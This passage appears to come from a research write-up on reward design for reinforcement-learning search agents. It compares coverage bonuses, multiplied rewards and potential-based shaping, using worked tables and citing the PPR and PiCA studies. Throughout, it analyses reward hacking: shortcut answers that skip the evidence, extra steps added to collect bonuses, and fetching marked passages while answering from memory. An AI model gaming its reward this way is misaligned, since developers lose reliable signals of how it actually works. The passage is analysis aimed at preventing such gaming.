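PPR's rule did best on all three sets. Without normalisation, the agent did worse than Search-R1 (0.429). Most of the shortfall was on PopQA, and on the other two sets the agent scored about the same as when the scores were added to the final reward. Xu and colleagues report that training rewards could collapse under the other rules, so a single failed run may explain the low PopQA score. The comparison also leaves out multi-hop questions, where intermediate steps matter most.

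The rule does little to discourage a shortcut that leads to a right answer. Such a shortcut earns 1.2 if it takes one step that scores 0.2. A careful attempt with two steps that score 0.9 each earns 2.8 if its answer is right but −0.2 if it is wrong. Because every step before a right answer earns something, an agent could also raise its total by adding unnecessary steps. This didn't become a problem in Xu and colleagues' experiments, where they allowed only two or three turns per question and the agent settled on a single search.

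### The five attempts under gating and multiplication

The fragrance question shows how strict a rule must be for training to discourage the shortcut. The careful attempt covers all three marked facts, the attempt that leaves out the state covers two, and the other three cover none. The table gives the advantages under each rule.

| Rule | Careful attempt | Copies the place name | Leaves out the state | Other two attempts |
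|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | +1.10 | +1.10 | −0.73 | −0.73 |
| Plain addition, 0.25 × coverage | +1.29 | +0.87 | −0.53 | −0.81 |
| 0.25 × coverage for right answers only | +1.29 | +0.88 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Zhang and colleagues' formula, α = 0.3 | +1.38 | +0.75 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Outcome × coverage | +1.79 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |

Restricting the bonus to right answers leaves the shortcut's advantage at +0.88, almost the same as with plain addition. The main change is that the attempt omitting the state loses its credit for finding two of the facts. If the bonus has weight w, the group's mean reward is 0.4 + 0.2w, while the shortcut still gets a reward of 1, so its advantage becomes negative only when w is greater than 3. This corresponds to an α above 0.75 in Zhang and colleagues' formula, and they tested nothing higher than 0.5.

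With the bonus, the shortcut does even better if it is the only attempt to reach the right answer, which is likely early in training. Its advantage is then +1.79. With multiplication instead, all five rewards would be zero, so the agent would learn nothing from the group.

Multiplication discourages this shortcut because its coverage is zero. If the search had happened to retrieve one of the three marked facts, the shortcut would earn a reward of 1/3 and get an advantage of +0.15. In this group, the shortcut's advantage is negative only if its coverage is below 1/4.

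The stricter rule also penalizes right answers whose evidence the annotators missed. Suppose an agent identifies the singer and reads her birthplace on reliable pages that nobody marked. Its coverage is zero, so it gets the same −0.45 reward as an agent that took the shortcut. This could happen often, since agents in STAMP's data that found none of the expected evidence still answered correctly 18.0% of the time. Some of those answers were probably guesses, but the list of expected evidence doesn't include every valid way to find an answer.

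Multiplying the outcome by coverage can help when a gold passage is missing from the corpus. If the agent can't retrieve any of the marked evidence, every attempt earns zero, so the question doesn't affect training and lucky guesses aren't rewarded. When Zhao and colleagues removed such questions, their agents improved. No published experiment seems to have trained a search agent with a multiplied reward, so it is unclear whether this benefit would outweigh the harm.

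### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ideally, an extra reward would help an agent learn without changing what it should ultimately learn to do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of reward does this. Let a state be everything that has happened in an attempt so far, and let a policy be a rule for choosing the next action. Developers can assign any number they like, called a potential and written Φ, to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

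$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. The theorem states that the policies that are best with this extra reward are exactly the ones that were best without it.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting, when γ is 1. The extra rewards then add up to the final potential minus the starting one, like the rewards for stored facts described earlier. Klassen (2016) explains in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the final potential must be zero in this case, so the total is the same for every attempt at a question.

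Klassen also gives an example of a reward without this property. In a 1998 experiment, researchers trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and the agent learned to ride in circles near the start. With a potential-based reward, the agent would have lost whatever it gained by riding towards the goal when it rode back.

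Suppose the potential is evidence coverage and returns to zero when the agent answers. The table compares the careful attempt at the fragrance question with the shortcut.

| Event | Careful attempt | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| First search | +1/3 | 0 |
| Second search | +2/3 | no search |
| Potential returns to zero | −1 | 0 |
| Right answer | +1 | +1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

The coverage rewards described earlier leave out the −1, so the careful attempt gets a higher total. This is why those rewards can discourage a shortcut. With the −1 included, the two totals would be equal, and GRPO would give both attempts the same advantage.

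Potential-based rewards can still speed up algorithms that estimate the value of individual steps, because they provide earlier feedback. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several such algorithms, adding these rewards has the same effect as using the potential to adjust the initial estimates of each action's value.

This could help when careful reading is the better policy but the agent is still bad at it. In the earlier worked example, a good potential might help the agent improve its careful reading from 40% to 85% accuracy sooner. But on questions where the shortcut always works, the shortcut already earns the highest possible outcome reward, and no potential can make it score lower than careful reading. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note that these rewards preserve the whole ranking of policies by total reward, so a shortcut that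 scores higher than careful reading without them will still score higher with them.

*PiCA* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to search agents. It trains a separate model to predict the probability f that an attempt will end with a right answer, and uses log f as the potential. A search that raises f from 0.2 to 0.5 earns log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. For a right answer, f should end at 1, so log f should end at 0, as the theorem requires. Two attempts that reach the right answer should therefore receive the same total from these rewards, even if one took a shortcut.

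Liu and colleagues also subtract a penalty for each turn from the third onwards, to keep the agent from collecting rewards through extra searches. The penalty doesn't come from a potential, so it can change which policy is best. If a careful attempt needs four searches and a shortcut needs one, the penalty favours the shortcut. With a 3-billion-parameter model, PiCA averaged 0.396 exact match, against 0.325 for Search-R1 in the same tests. As in PPR's tests, this Search-R1 baseline scored well below Jin and colleagues' own agents of that size, so the real improvement may be much smaller.

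Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, can make a worse policy score best in some tasks, unless the developer knows more about the task. A reward meant to rule out a successful shortcut must change which policy is best, so it carries this risk. The agent then has an incentive to raise the new score by any means available.

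If the outcome reward were multiplied by coverage, for example, an agent could earn the full reward by retrieving every marked passage, ignoring them and answering correctly from memory. Rewarding the agent for changing its answer when a passage changes would discourage this but, as noted earlier, could make it too ready to trust false passages.
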